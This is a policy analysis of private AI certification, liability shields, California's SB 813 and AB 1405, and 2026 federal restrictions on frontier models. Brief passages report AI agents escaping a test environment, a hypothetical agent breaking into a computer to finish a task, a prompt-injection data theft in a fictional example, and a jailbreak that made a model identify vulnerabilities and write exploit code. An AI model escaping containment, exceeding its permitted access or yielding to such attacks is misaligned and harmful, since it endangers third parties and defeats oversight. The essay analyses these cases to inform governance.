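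Ball prefers private certifiers partly because he expects interest groups to capture a single AI agency. He also thinks agencies adopt technology slowly and that Congress underfunds even work that both parties support. He cites the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which uses outdated computer systems. Competing certifiers could specialize in areas such as startups or open-weight models, and could use AI to write tests and monitor companies. They could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

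### From all lawsuits to misuse by customers

Ball first published the proposal in his newsletter, where he proposed protecting certified developers from all tort liability in the state. One reader objected that this would give companies too little reason to care about results. In the paper, Ball narrowed the protection to liability for harm that other people cause by misusing a developer's models.

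Under the narrower version, people could still sue a developer under statutes like civil rights and consumer protection laws, over accidents on its premises, or over its own use of its models. For example, Ball thinks OpenAI could and probably should face liability if one of its models escaped from a test environment and defrauded people online.

The change would have mattered after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents also escaped from a test. If OpenAI had been certified under Ball's first version, Hugging Face could have won a tort claim only by proving recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. Under the paper's version, it could have sued for ordinary negligence. Neither version would block the California attorney general's lawsuit, which relies on a statute.

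A harder case would arise if a customer gave an agent an innocent task and the agent completed it by breaking into someone's computer. The customer would not obviously have misused the model, so under the paper's wording the developer would probably have no protection. But the developer could argue that the customer misused the model by setting up the agent carelessly. As agents take on more work, courts would have to settle many such disputes, which would bring back some of the uncertainty Ball wants to remove.

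Ball also offers weaker versions of the shield. It could cover only incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that limit, the developer might have no protection, or courts might presume that it took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A legislature could also apply this presumption to every claim, although Ball expects that some companies would then not bother to join. He admits that a damage limit would be hard to apply, because courts usually work out the damage during the lawsuit that the shield is supposed to prevent. The law would have to name a neutral party to estimate the damage first.

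### Why Ball does not want to rely on lawsuits

Ball had already objected to SB 1047 because it would have left juries to settle questions that experts cannot answer. In the paper, he adds that cases reach the courts in a chance order, so the first legal standard for AI safety might come from an unusual case that reveals little about the main risks. He fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months while they compete with China.

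He also argues that liability can encourage companies to keep quiet about unlikely dangers. Suppose a developer finds a way to misuse its model that no outside researcher has noticed. The danger is unlikely but severe, and very expensive to fix. If the developer says nothing and disaster follows, it can argue in court that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A written report on the danger would make that defence much weaker.

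Lawyers who advise companies not to put safety concerns in writing make this problem worse. Ball's system would only partly solve it. A certified company would have less to fear from a written record, and hiding a danger from its certifier might count as deceit. But the certifier might order an expensive fix once it learned of the danger. If the company did nothing, the record would help a victim prove recklessness, which usually means ignoring a known risk. A company could avoid both outcomes by not looking for unlikely dangers.

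Ball wants to protect developers from misuse claims in particular because, he argues, AI resembles electricity and the telephone network. Victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He imagines a world of apelike humans in which someone finds a spring whose water gives people full intelligence and starts selling it. He doubts anyone would keep selling the water if they were liable for everything people did with their intelligence.

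The comparison with power companies is weaker for AI companies that run models on their own servers. These companies can watch for suspicious customers and train a model to refuse dangerous requests, while a power company cannot tell what its electricity is for. Ball accepts much of this. He writes that if AI agents committed 10,000 frauds a day, it would be unfair to leave the whole problem to the police and taxpayers, and that developers should bear some of the cost of the harm. He relies on certification rather than lawsuits to make them do so.

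Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the draft of California's frontier AI report, called safe harbors "a risky bet" while the size of the risks and the best precautions remain uncertain. In the fuller text that LawAI published, they argue that the case for liability is especially strong when the victim is an outsider. If hackers use a model to attack a hospital, for example, the hospital has no contract with the developer and no chance to negotiate over who pays, as a business buying access to the model can. Ball's shield would apply to many claims by such victims.

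### What the shield is worth to a company

A hypothetical example shows when a company would want to be certified. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $5 billion lawsuit, so its expected cost is $100 million a year. The shield covers 80% of this, and the rest comes from claims it excludes. Certification, including the audit and the extra safeguards it requires, costs $30 million a year, so the developer gains because it avoids $80 million in expected liability. A second developer faces the same certification cost and the same size of lawsuit, but has only a 0.2% chance of losing one. The shield would save it $8 million a year, which is less than certification costs.

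| | Developer with a 2% risk | Developer with a 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of lawsuits per year | $100 million | $10 million |
| Amount the shield saves | $80 million | $8 million |
| Cost of certification | $30 million | $30 million |
| Net result of joining | Gain of $50 million | Loss of $22 million |

The break-even point is a risk of 0.75%. If every developer's risk were 0.2%, none would join for the shield alone. If the risks differed, the developers most likely to cause harm would gain the most from joining, and a weak certifier might accept them.

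The shield also reduces a developer's financial incentive to take extra care. Suppose the first developer could halve its risk to 1% by spending another $20 million a year on monitoring its customers. Without the shield, the monitoring would cut its expected legal costs by $50 million, so it would be worth buying. With the shield, the monitoring would protect people just as much, but the developer would pay only 20% of those legal costs and so would save just $10 million. It would therefore not buy the monitoring unless its certifier required it.

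A good certifier would insist on the monitoring but could not demand much more. With it, the developer's total expected cost is $60 million inside the system and $70 million outside. If the certifier added $15 million of safeguards that did not reduce the developer's legal risk, the developer would do better to leave. So a voluntary standard can never cost a company much more than the shield and any other benefits of membership are worth to it.

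Ball told critics who worried about lost incentives that liability does not work well for the largest harms anyway, because companies tend to ignore risks that would bankrupt them. For smaller harms, he did not trust courts to reach the right decisions. His first point may well be true of a small developer, but it is no reason to remove the incentive from one that could afford to pay damages. His optional damage limit would restore that incentive for the largest cases. If the shield did not apply above $500 million, a developer would have no protection from a $5 billion lawsuit, but the shield would then be worth far less and fewer companies would join.

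Ball also expects certification to help companies sell AI to businesses, particularly in regulated industries, which would give them another reason to join. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, makes a similar argument for audits that come with no legal protection. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), he suggests that business customers, insurers or investors could push AI companies to hire independent auditors. (Fathom is one of his institute's funders.) If commercial pressure is strong enough, governments would not need to take away victims' right to sue in order to get companies audited.

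### Competition for the weakest certifier

After Ball published the first version of his proposal, Brundage invited the public to debate it in a shared document. In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, Brundage called the idea appealing and said it deserved serious consideration because AI policy was urgent. He left the debate unresolved and was not sure he endorsed all of his own comments.

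One critique from that document, which a reader reposted under Ball's proposal, was that certifiers would have a clear incentive to keep their standards low because AI developers would be their customers. Ball had anticipated this with a story about two fictional developers, Ganthropic and BlopenAI, that both choose a certifier people suspect of being lax. Ganthropic then releases a model vulnerable to a well-known prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. Good defences exist but need a lot of computing power. An attacker steals the data of hundreds of millions of people.

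State attorneys general investigate and find that the certifier had secretly agreed to overlook some of Ganthropic's failings. The certifier loses its licence, and both developers lose their liability protection. BlopenAI has done nothing wrong and can find another certifier, but Ganthropic may struggle to find one willing to take the risk. Ball argues that sensible companies would foresee this and avoid lax certifiers.

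The threat of revocation probably works best when there are many certifiers and each has few customers. If all the leading developers used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once, and a commission might hesitate to do it. Ball described revocation as very expensive for a state and said the harm would have to be quite bad to justify it. Certifiers could therefore expect to keep their licences after smaller failures. It is also unclear whether revocation would help people already harmed. Ball suggested that a law could make companies retroactively liable for the harm that led to revocation, which implies that the basic version of his proposal would not.

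When a critic asked for a working example, Ball pointed to the Alternative Investment Market, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. To list there, a company must hire an approved adviser, which checks that the company meets the rules, monitors it and reports breaches to the exchange. The advisers compete for clients, much as certifiers would. But a company cannot list without an adviser, whereas an AI developer could leave Ball's system and keep releasing models.

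The same critic proposed that certifiers put up their own money, which they would lose if they did poor work. Under Ball's proposal they would risk only future income, and a certifier that wanted quick profits might accept that. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* goes further. A nonprofit would run a common fund that selects and pays the assessors, so developers would no longer choose them. This deals with the conflict of interest much more directly than the threat of revocation, but it would end most of the competition that Ball values. Certifiers would compete to please the fund, and the system would depend heavily on who ran it.

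### Whether the tests are good enough

Critics also doubted that anyone could yet certify an advanced AI system as safe. One wrote that no safety assessment he had seen came close to justifying a certificate. Ball conceded that this was still true, though less so than a year earlier. He expected the tests to be more mature by the time a law could take effect, which he thought was about a year away.

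Even without a reliable way to measure a model's overall risk, auditors can usefully check whether a company protects its model weights, monitors its customers and runs the evaluations it has promised. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for rigorous outside assessment of such practices. (Ball is one of the many co-authors, who do not necessarily endorse all of it.) But under Ball's proposal, a successful audit would also block lawsuits. If a developer followed every known good practice and its model still helped someone attack a hospital, the hospital could not recover its losses from the developer, even if it could show that a careful company would have done more.

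Several readers asked why Ball did not propose insurance instead. An insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a risk, so it has a better reason to be strict than a certifier that collects a fee. Ball replied that insurers did not want this business because nobody had enough data to model the risks. He expected his system to speed up the use of AI, which would produce the data insurers need. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* supports his description of the market. Insurers cannot see which models their customers use or verify the safeguards those customers describe. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

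One reader answered that certifiers would have exactly the same problem as insurers. This seems largely right, because if nobody can estimate how likely a disaster is, a certifier cannot know whether its standard has made one unlikely enough. But an insurer can refuse to sell a policy, while a certifier that refused to certify anyone would have no customers.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a mid-2026 essay, revives the idea and would require developers to buy liability insurance. The requirement would create demand, but it would not give insurers the missing data, so they might charge very high prices or refuse to cover the worst cases. Audits could help by showing insurers how a company manages its risks. Insurance and certification could therefore support each other, as long as the shield did not remove the liability the insurance was meant to cover.

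### Companies that would stay outside

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, broadly shares Ball's preference for markets but doubts that the incentives would work in the most important cases. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, he imagines a company that believes it is about to release a world-changing system. It might not care about a lawsuit that would take years to reach court, so it would have no reason to join the scheme. Leicht thinks such cases are rare but would lead to many of the worst outcomes.

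A government could respond by inspecting the company or delaying the release, but a certifier has no authority over a company that has not joined. Leicht therefore wants governments to keep their own experts, even though those experts would do much the same work as the certifiers. He worries that politicians would see less need to pay for government experts once private bodies appeared to be handling the problem.

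*Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch, compares certifiers to the rating agencies of 2008 and argues that private governance takes effect mostly after harm has occurred. That is a little unfair to Ball, whose certifiers would set standards and audit companies beforehand. But they could not stop a release. They could only withdraw the liability shield, and a company that expected to transform the world might not care about losing it.

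Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* now largely concedes the point. Fathom thinks participation should not be optional for catastrophic risks, including loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves, because the stakes are too high. It would keep a voluntary system for ordinary harm to people and property. This brings its position on catastrophic risks closer to what Hadfield and Clark first proposed. Ball's later proposals also rely more on mandatory audits.

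Leicht's other objection is that Ball's plan depends on the legal uncertainty it criticizes. Ball had written that he "rejects the casino" of unpredictable lawsuits, but Leicht replies that companies would join only while they feared those lawsuits. The invented example supports him, because if tort reform cut a careful developer's risk from 2% to 0.2%, the developer would no longer have a financial reason to seek certification. Supporters of the certification system might then resist changes that would make the law fairer, and new industries without their own certifiers would still face the old rules. A legislature could avoid this by making audits compulsory, but then it would not need to offer a shield in return.

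Leicht also worries that national security concerns could undermine the certification system. The government might exempt models it considers strategically important, to keep private auditors from learning about them or slowing them down. Favoured developers would then work under looser rules than everyone else. Alternatively, the government might require security so expensive that only a few certifiers could afford to enter the market, which would in practice let officials decide who could be a certifier.

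Ball gives only a partial answer. He expects companies to trust a neutral private body with commercial secrets more readily than an agency that might use the information against them. He also lists government tests for national security risks among the safeguards the system should encourage. This assumes that officials would run their tests and leave the rest to the certifiers. By mid-2026, officials were holding back new models without a clear standard for releasing them, so a developer with a private certificate would still not have known when it could go ahead.

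## California's SB 813 and the loss of the liability shield

California State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, began as a scheme much like Ball's, offering AI companies protection from lawsuits if a private body certified their models. McNerney removed that protection before Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The law keeps the private verifiers but gives companies little legal reason to hire one.

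### The 2025 bill

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records. McNerney replaced the whole text that March (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the new text, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. Each applicant would have needed a plan for auditing AI models and for dealing with severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act autonomously or escape. The attorney general could have rejected a plan but not changed it.

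If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence unless the defendant had acted intentionally. Ball's own proposal offered less protection, since developers would have lost it for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

The shield also covered companies that used a certified model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 29 April, gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the software's developer.

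Committee staff added that the shield would discourage such companies from looking for dangers, because a company unaware of a danger cannot have intended the harm. Ball had argued nearly the opposite, that liability discourages companies from investigating and recording unlikely dangers. Both can be right, because any rule that makes a company worse off for knowing about a danger gives it a reason not to look.

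Fathom, the nonprofit where Ball developed his proposal, sponsored the bill. It told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified to become certifiers and that it was one of them. The bill would have created a market that Fathom hoped to enter, though this doesn't make its arguments wrong.

### Who removed the shield

Some of the strongest opposition came from lawyers who represent injured people. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a company could already tell a court that it had followed a good safety standard. The group saw no reason for victims to lose their right to sue if the certifier's standard was poor. Three advocacy groups, including the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, urged McNerney to delete the shield altogether.

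Ball had expected legal protection to attract companies, but business groups opposed the bill too, although some of their members would have gained that protection. The California Chamber of Commerce complained about undefined terms such as "heightened care". TechNet, a technology trade association, preferred established standards bodies and worried that the certifiers would exclude industry experts.

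McNerney weakened the shield at the Judiciary Committee's hearing. A certified developer would get a rebuttable presumption instead of a complete defence, so the court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care until someone produced evidence to the contrary. Companies that only used the model would get no protection.

The presumption probably gave defendants little protection. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person already has to prove that the defendant was careless, and the evidence for that would usually overcome the presumption too. The presumption also gave no obvious help against strict liability, under which even careful defendants must pay.

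The committee approved the amended bill by 10 votes to 0, but it stalled over the following month. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned of possibly significant costs for the state's Department of Justice, which would have had to designate the certifiers. It also predicted that the presumption would burden the courts. The Appropriations Committee held the bill on 23 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

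McNerney deleted the presumption when he rewrote the bill on 5 January 2026. The legislature's later analyses do not explain why. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), written that month, still repeated the old warning about the presumption's cost to the courts.

McNerney most likely removed the shield because the objections of 2025 had made it too difficult to defend. The lists of registered opponents partly support this. In January, they still included the Consumer Attorneys and the three advocacy groups. By July, those four were no longer listed, and the remaining opponents were business groups. This evidence is circumstantial, because McNerney also changed much else in the bill between those dates.

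### From a commission to an agency

The January 2026 version called the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs) and would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission to designate them. The commission would have had eight members, including the attorney general, the state's director of emergency services and representatives of workers, civil society and universities. Members could not have worked for AI companies or held shares in them, except through funds, and would have had to wait a year after leaving the commission before working for an IVO.

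Each IVO would have had to define an acceptable level of risk, set measurable targets and check whether the models it had verified met them. Like Ball's proposal, this left the main judgement about risk to private bodies, although the commission could reject applicants with inadequate plans. An IVO could lose its designation if a model it had verified caused the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to guard against.

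A company would have received no legal protection in return. TechNet objected that the framework "lacks clear incentives", which seems fair. The Abundance Institute, where Chilson heads AI policy, also opposed the bill at this stage.

In June, McNerney gave the commission a larger role. It would have written minimum standards for complying with state law and stricter ones for companies that wanted to show they exceeded the minimum. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes both sides of the argument over this version. The Alliance for Secure AI liked that experts could update the standards without new legislation. The commission had by then lost a member, leaving seven, and the Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses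 AI.

In August, amendments removed the commission and both sets of standards. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the same day with no votes against.

| | 2025 bill | January 2026 bill | Law signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates verifiers | The attorney general | A new state commission | The Government Operations Agency |
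| What a company gains in court | A complete defence unless the harm was intentional; from May, a presumption of reasonable care | Nothing | The audit counts as evidence but does not settle the case |
| What developers must do | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| What verifiers must report each year | Certifications, combined results, corrective measures and an audit of their own independence | Much the same | Their methods and any changes in governance or funding that affect their independence |

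### What the law does

The signed text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide what an IVO needs to qualify. The agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology, must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, a sound way of assessing risk, and independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending IVOs that mislead the state, break the rules or have cybersecurity lapses. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO.

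The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. This addresses TechNet's complaint that the original scheme left industry out.

No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to build or release a model. The law sets no fines, so the agency's main sanction is to take away a verifier's designation. Each IVO's annual report must summarize how the IVO works, but not how many models failed its assessment or whether companies fixed the problems it found, so legislators will learn less from these reports than they would have under earlier versions of the bill.

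In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Suppose an AI agent that manages a warehouse's cooling system shuts it down by mistake and ruins $3 million worth of vaccines. An IVO had audited the model, but the developer had skipped a test that a careful company would have run.

- Under the March 2025 text, the owner of the vaccines would have recovered nothing from the developer, because carelessness is not intent.
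- Under the May 2025 text, the court would have begun by assuming that the developer took reasonable care. The owner would have answered with expert testimony about the skipped test, and the case would have continued much as it does without any certificate.
- Under the signed law, the jury can consider both the audit and the skipped test and decide how much weight each deserves.

The last outcome is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do in 2025. The clause also refers only to an audit taking place, not to a favourable result, so a critical audit could presumably help the victim. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

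The riskier developer in the earlier example had good reason to join Ball's scheme because the shield saved it far more than certification cost. Under SB 813, it would lose most of that saving and need another reason to pay for certification, such as customers or insurers who insist on an audit.

Losing the shield still has advantages. Victims keep their right to sue, and a careless developer has to pay for the damage it causes. A lax verifier also does less harm, because its approval no longer blocks lawsuits.

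### AB 1405 and the missing audits

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote it, coordinated it with McNerney's bill. The registry covers AI auditors in general, while the IVO label is for those that have shown the state they can assess risk.

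A 2025 draft of AB 1405 focused on audits required by legislation or regulations. But California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits by July 2026, according to the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Several bills had included such a requirement, but it was later removed. An earlier version of SB 53, for example, would have made large frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year.

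Business groups that opposed AB 1405 described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent", without standard procedures or rules of professional conduct. Committee staff concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a system for deciding who could perform them and how.

SB 813 and AB 1405 can therefore be useful even if few companies volunteer. If California later requires audits, as Illinois already does, it will have a register of auditors and a way to remove bad ones. For now, the state has only agreed to decide who is qualified to assess AI's safety risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney claimed more when Newsom signed the bill. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he said that California was "taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks".

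### Can a paid verifier be independent?

Stout attacked the general idea of IVOs in May 2026. His more fundamental objection was that they assess whole systems, although the danger usually comes from particular capabilities. He also worried that verifiers may soften their judgements to keep the companies that pay them as clients. He compared them to the credit rating agencies of 2008, which collected fees from the issuers of the debt they rated.

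Stout also objected that private verification needs a great deal of state power. A verifier must have a licence, access to a company's private systems, and the authority to demand information and withdraw a certificate. He argued that this merely reorganizes government oversight around a new set of intermediaries. He doubted that the law could define AI's capabilities precisely enough for anyone to audit them.

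SB 813 mostly avoids giving the state too much power, but in doing so it makes its verifiers, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), more dependent on the companies they assess. An IVO cannot demand anything from a company that has not hired it, and a company that dislikes an IVO's questions can end the relationship when the contract allows. An IVO is sure to get only the information the company agrees to provide.

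The comparison with rating agencies is good but incomplete. Issuers needed high ratings because many investors could not buy their debt without them. An AI company gains much less from a favourable audit under SB 813, so it has less reason to shop around for a lenient verifier. It would have more reason if a later law made a favourable audit much more valuable by making audits compulsory or restoring the liability shield.

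Fathom answered that private bodies already do similar work well. In its argument for the January version, it cited the Financial Accounting Standards Board (which writes American accounting rules), the cybersecurity frameworks of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and LEED, a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings. The first two are weak replies to Stout because these organisations write standards but do not check whether particular companies meet them. LEED is a closer comparison, but a building that wastes energy is far less dangerous than a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

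Supporters could also point to the safeguards in the final law. An IVO may not let a company control its conclusions, and it may charge "reasonable market rates" but cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. A developer therefore cannot pay more for a favourable report, but it can hire a friendlier IVO the next year. If an IVO earns $3 million a year from one developer, it could lose all of that income after a critical report.

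Anthropic, which supported SB 813, has suggested stronger safeguards that the bill does not require. In a policy framework described in the Assembly committee's analysis, it called for evaluators to be paid from public money or a common fund, so that none would depend on a particular developer. It also wanted evaluators to see unredacted documents and publish their disagreements with the developer.

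Stout concedes to supporters that, in simulations, verification appears to make firms address underlying problems instead of protecting themselves from blame. He doesn't describe the simulations, and they are fairly weak evidence in any case. A simulation shows how firms respond to incentives its designers chose, so it can't establish whether a real verifier would criticize a client it depends on.

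### The experiment in Gujarat

Much better evidence comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested whether changing this arrangement would make the auditors more honest.

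Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they invented or adjusted the numbers. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard.

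The better audits also led the plants to pollute less. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much the plants' pollution readings typically varied), and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

| | Usual audits in Gujarat | Reformed audits in Gujarat | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The AI company |
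| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The AI company may pay |
| Fee | Negotiated with the plant | Fixed, with extra pay for accuracy in the second year | Market rate, and may not depend on the result |
| Re-checks of the auditor's work | No systematic ones | A random sample | None required |
| Is the audit compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No |

SB 813 is much closer to the Gujarat audit system that failed. It improves on that system by banning fees that depend on the result, but it lets developers choose their verifiers and replace them later. In Gujarat, a plant that disliked one auditor still had to hire another, while a Californian developer can stop paying for audits altogether.

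The experiment does not prove that Gujarat's reforms would work for AI. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The auditors were also measuring something simple. Engineers who test the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large difference suggests that one of them made a mistake or lied. Re-checking an AI evaluation would reveal less, because honest evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model would help a beginner make a weapon.

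Many parts of an AI audit are easier to check than the model's overall risk. A second team could confirm whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether its monitoring tools were on, and who had access to its model weights. Mistakes about these facts would suggest that the verifier had not looked carefully, even if nobody could agree on the overall risk.

A good audit also needs someone to act on it. Plant operators in Gujarat knew the state's pollution regulator received the reports and could punish serious violations, up to closing a plant. If an IVO finds a dangerous weakness in a Californian model, it can tell the company, but SB 813 does not require the IVO to report the weakness to the state or the company to fix it.

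The Government Operations Agency still has time to adopt some of Gujarat's methods. It must set criteria for managing conflicts of interest, and it could probably make IVOs accept random re-checks as a condition of their designation. Re-checks would cost far less than auditing every model twice. Central payment would be harder to introduce because SB 813 explicitly allows an IVO to take money from the company it assesses. The legislature would probably have to change the law before the agency could forbid this.

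## The June 2026 executive order and the September accord

California's SB 53 and SB 813 let companies release models without the state's approval. Federal officials went further in June 2026, when they restricted access to two of the world's most capable models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that let companies volunteer their models for government testing.

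### What the order asked of developers

On his first day back in office, Trump had scrapped a Biden administration rule that made AI developers share their safety test results with officials. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) call the new policy a striking reversal. The hacking abilities of recent models, especially Anthropic's Mythos, had alarmed officials in Washington.

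Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability that the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". They also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a company could ask whether a model met the threshold, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Thierer had wanted to leave frontier models to CAISI, but the order gives the main decision to the NSA.

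The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This fits the use-based approach that Thierer and Chilson prefer.

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump put off signing that version after objections from industry and from his former AI adviser David Sacks. The final text explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

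Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), described it as voluntary in form but noted that it created substantial government machinery. The order did not say what would happen after a test. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted that the order gave no specifics on safety testing and quoted someone asking what the government would do with a model it received 30 days early.

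### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while only a small group of cyber defenders could use Mythos. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The ban also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone.

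The department relied on export controls, which normally restrict foreign access to sensitive goods and technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of that power against a particular frontier model. Export controls were poorly suited to the problem, because officials feared that attackers could jailbreak Fable, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The directive would have let Anthropic keep serving an American criminal but required it to block its own Canadian engineers.

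The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. If this is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic had a strong financial interest in that result, although it says CAISI also tested Fable's safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

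On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

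Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. It works in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for testing. Lutnick's public explanation was too vague for another developer to learn what its own model would need. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that he described two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

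### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

Officials intervened earlier with OpenAI. The National Cyber Director's office and Ball's former employer, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

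OpenAI agreed and called the arrangement voluntary. The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reported that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". An unnamed source in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* said officials had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval.

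OpenAI said its own safety framework allowed the release. The strongest version of GPT-5.6 had found the beginnings of an exploit in the Firefox and Chrome browsers but not produced a working one, so OpenAI judged that it fell short of the framework's "critical" level for hacking. Officials evidently wanted something the framework did not provide, which is a problem for Ball's view that company frameworks are the best starting point for safety standards.

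The restriction was short. OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the models publicly two days later, as Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. That was 13 days after the preview began.

The voluntary framework did not exist during either restriction. Goryachev (2026) reports in a blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, that the White House reviewed the finished version with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The threshold for covered models was still classified.

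### A licence with unknown conditions

When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that it would work as a licensing system, regardless of its text. Later that month, he wrote in Hyperdimensional that events had proved him right. Companies now had to ask permission before releasing a frontier model, but officials had no standard for approving requests, so he expected them to refuse every one until they did. Even then, the standard might be secret, because the testing programme was classified.

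He considered the government's safety concerns serious but doubted its ability to turn them into a good standard. Officials had fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and the remaining staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the time since Mythos appeared.

Ball also thought the delays were expensive. Developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts three months, Fable's suspension took up about a fifth of it. He added that companies need many real users to improve their safeguards, and that limiting the best models to a few powerful institutions is itself dangerous.

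His prediction was too pessimistic, since the government cleared both models within three weeks without publishing a standard. But the lack of a published standard supports his complaint that companies could not know the conditions. Anthropic got its model back after private talks and several concessions, and a competitor cannot tell which concessions mattered.

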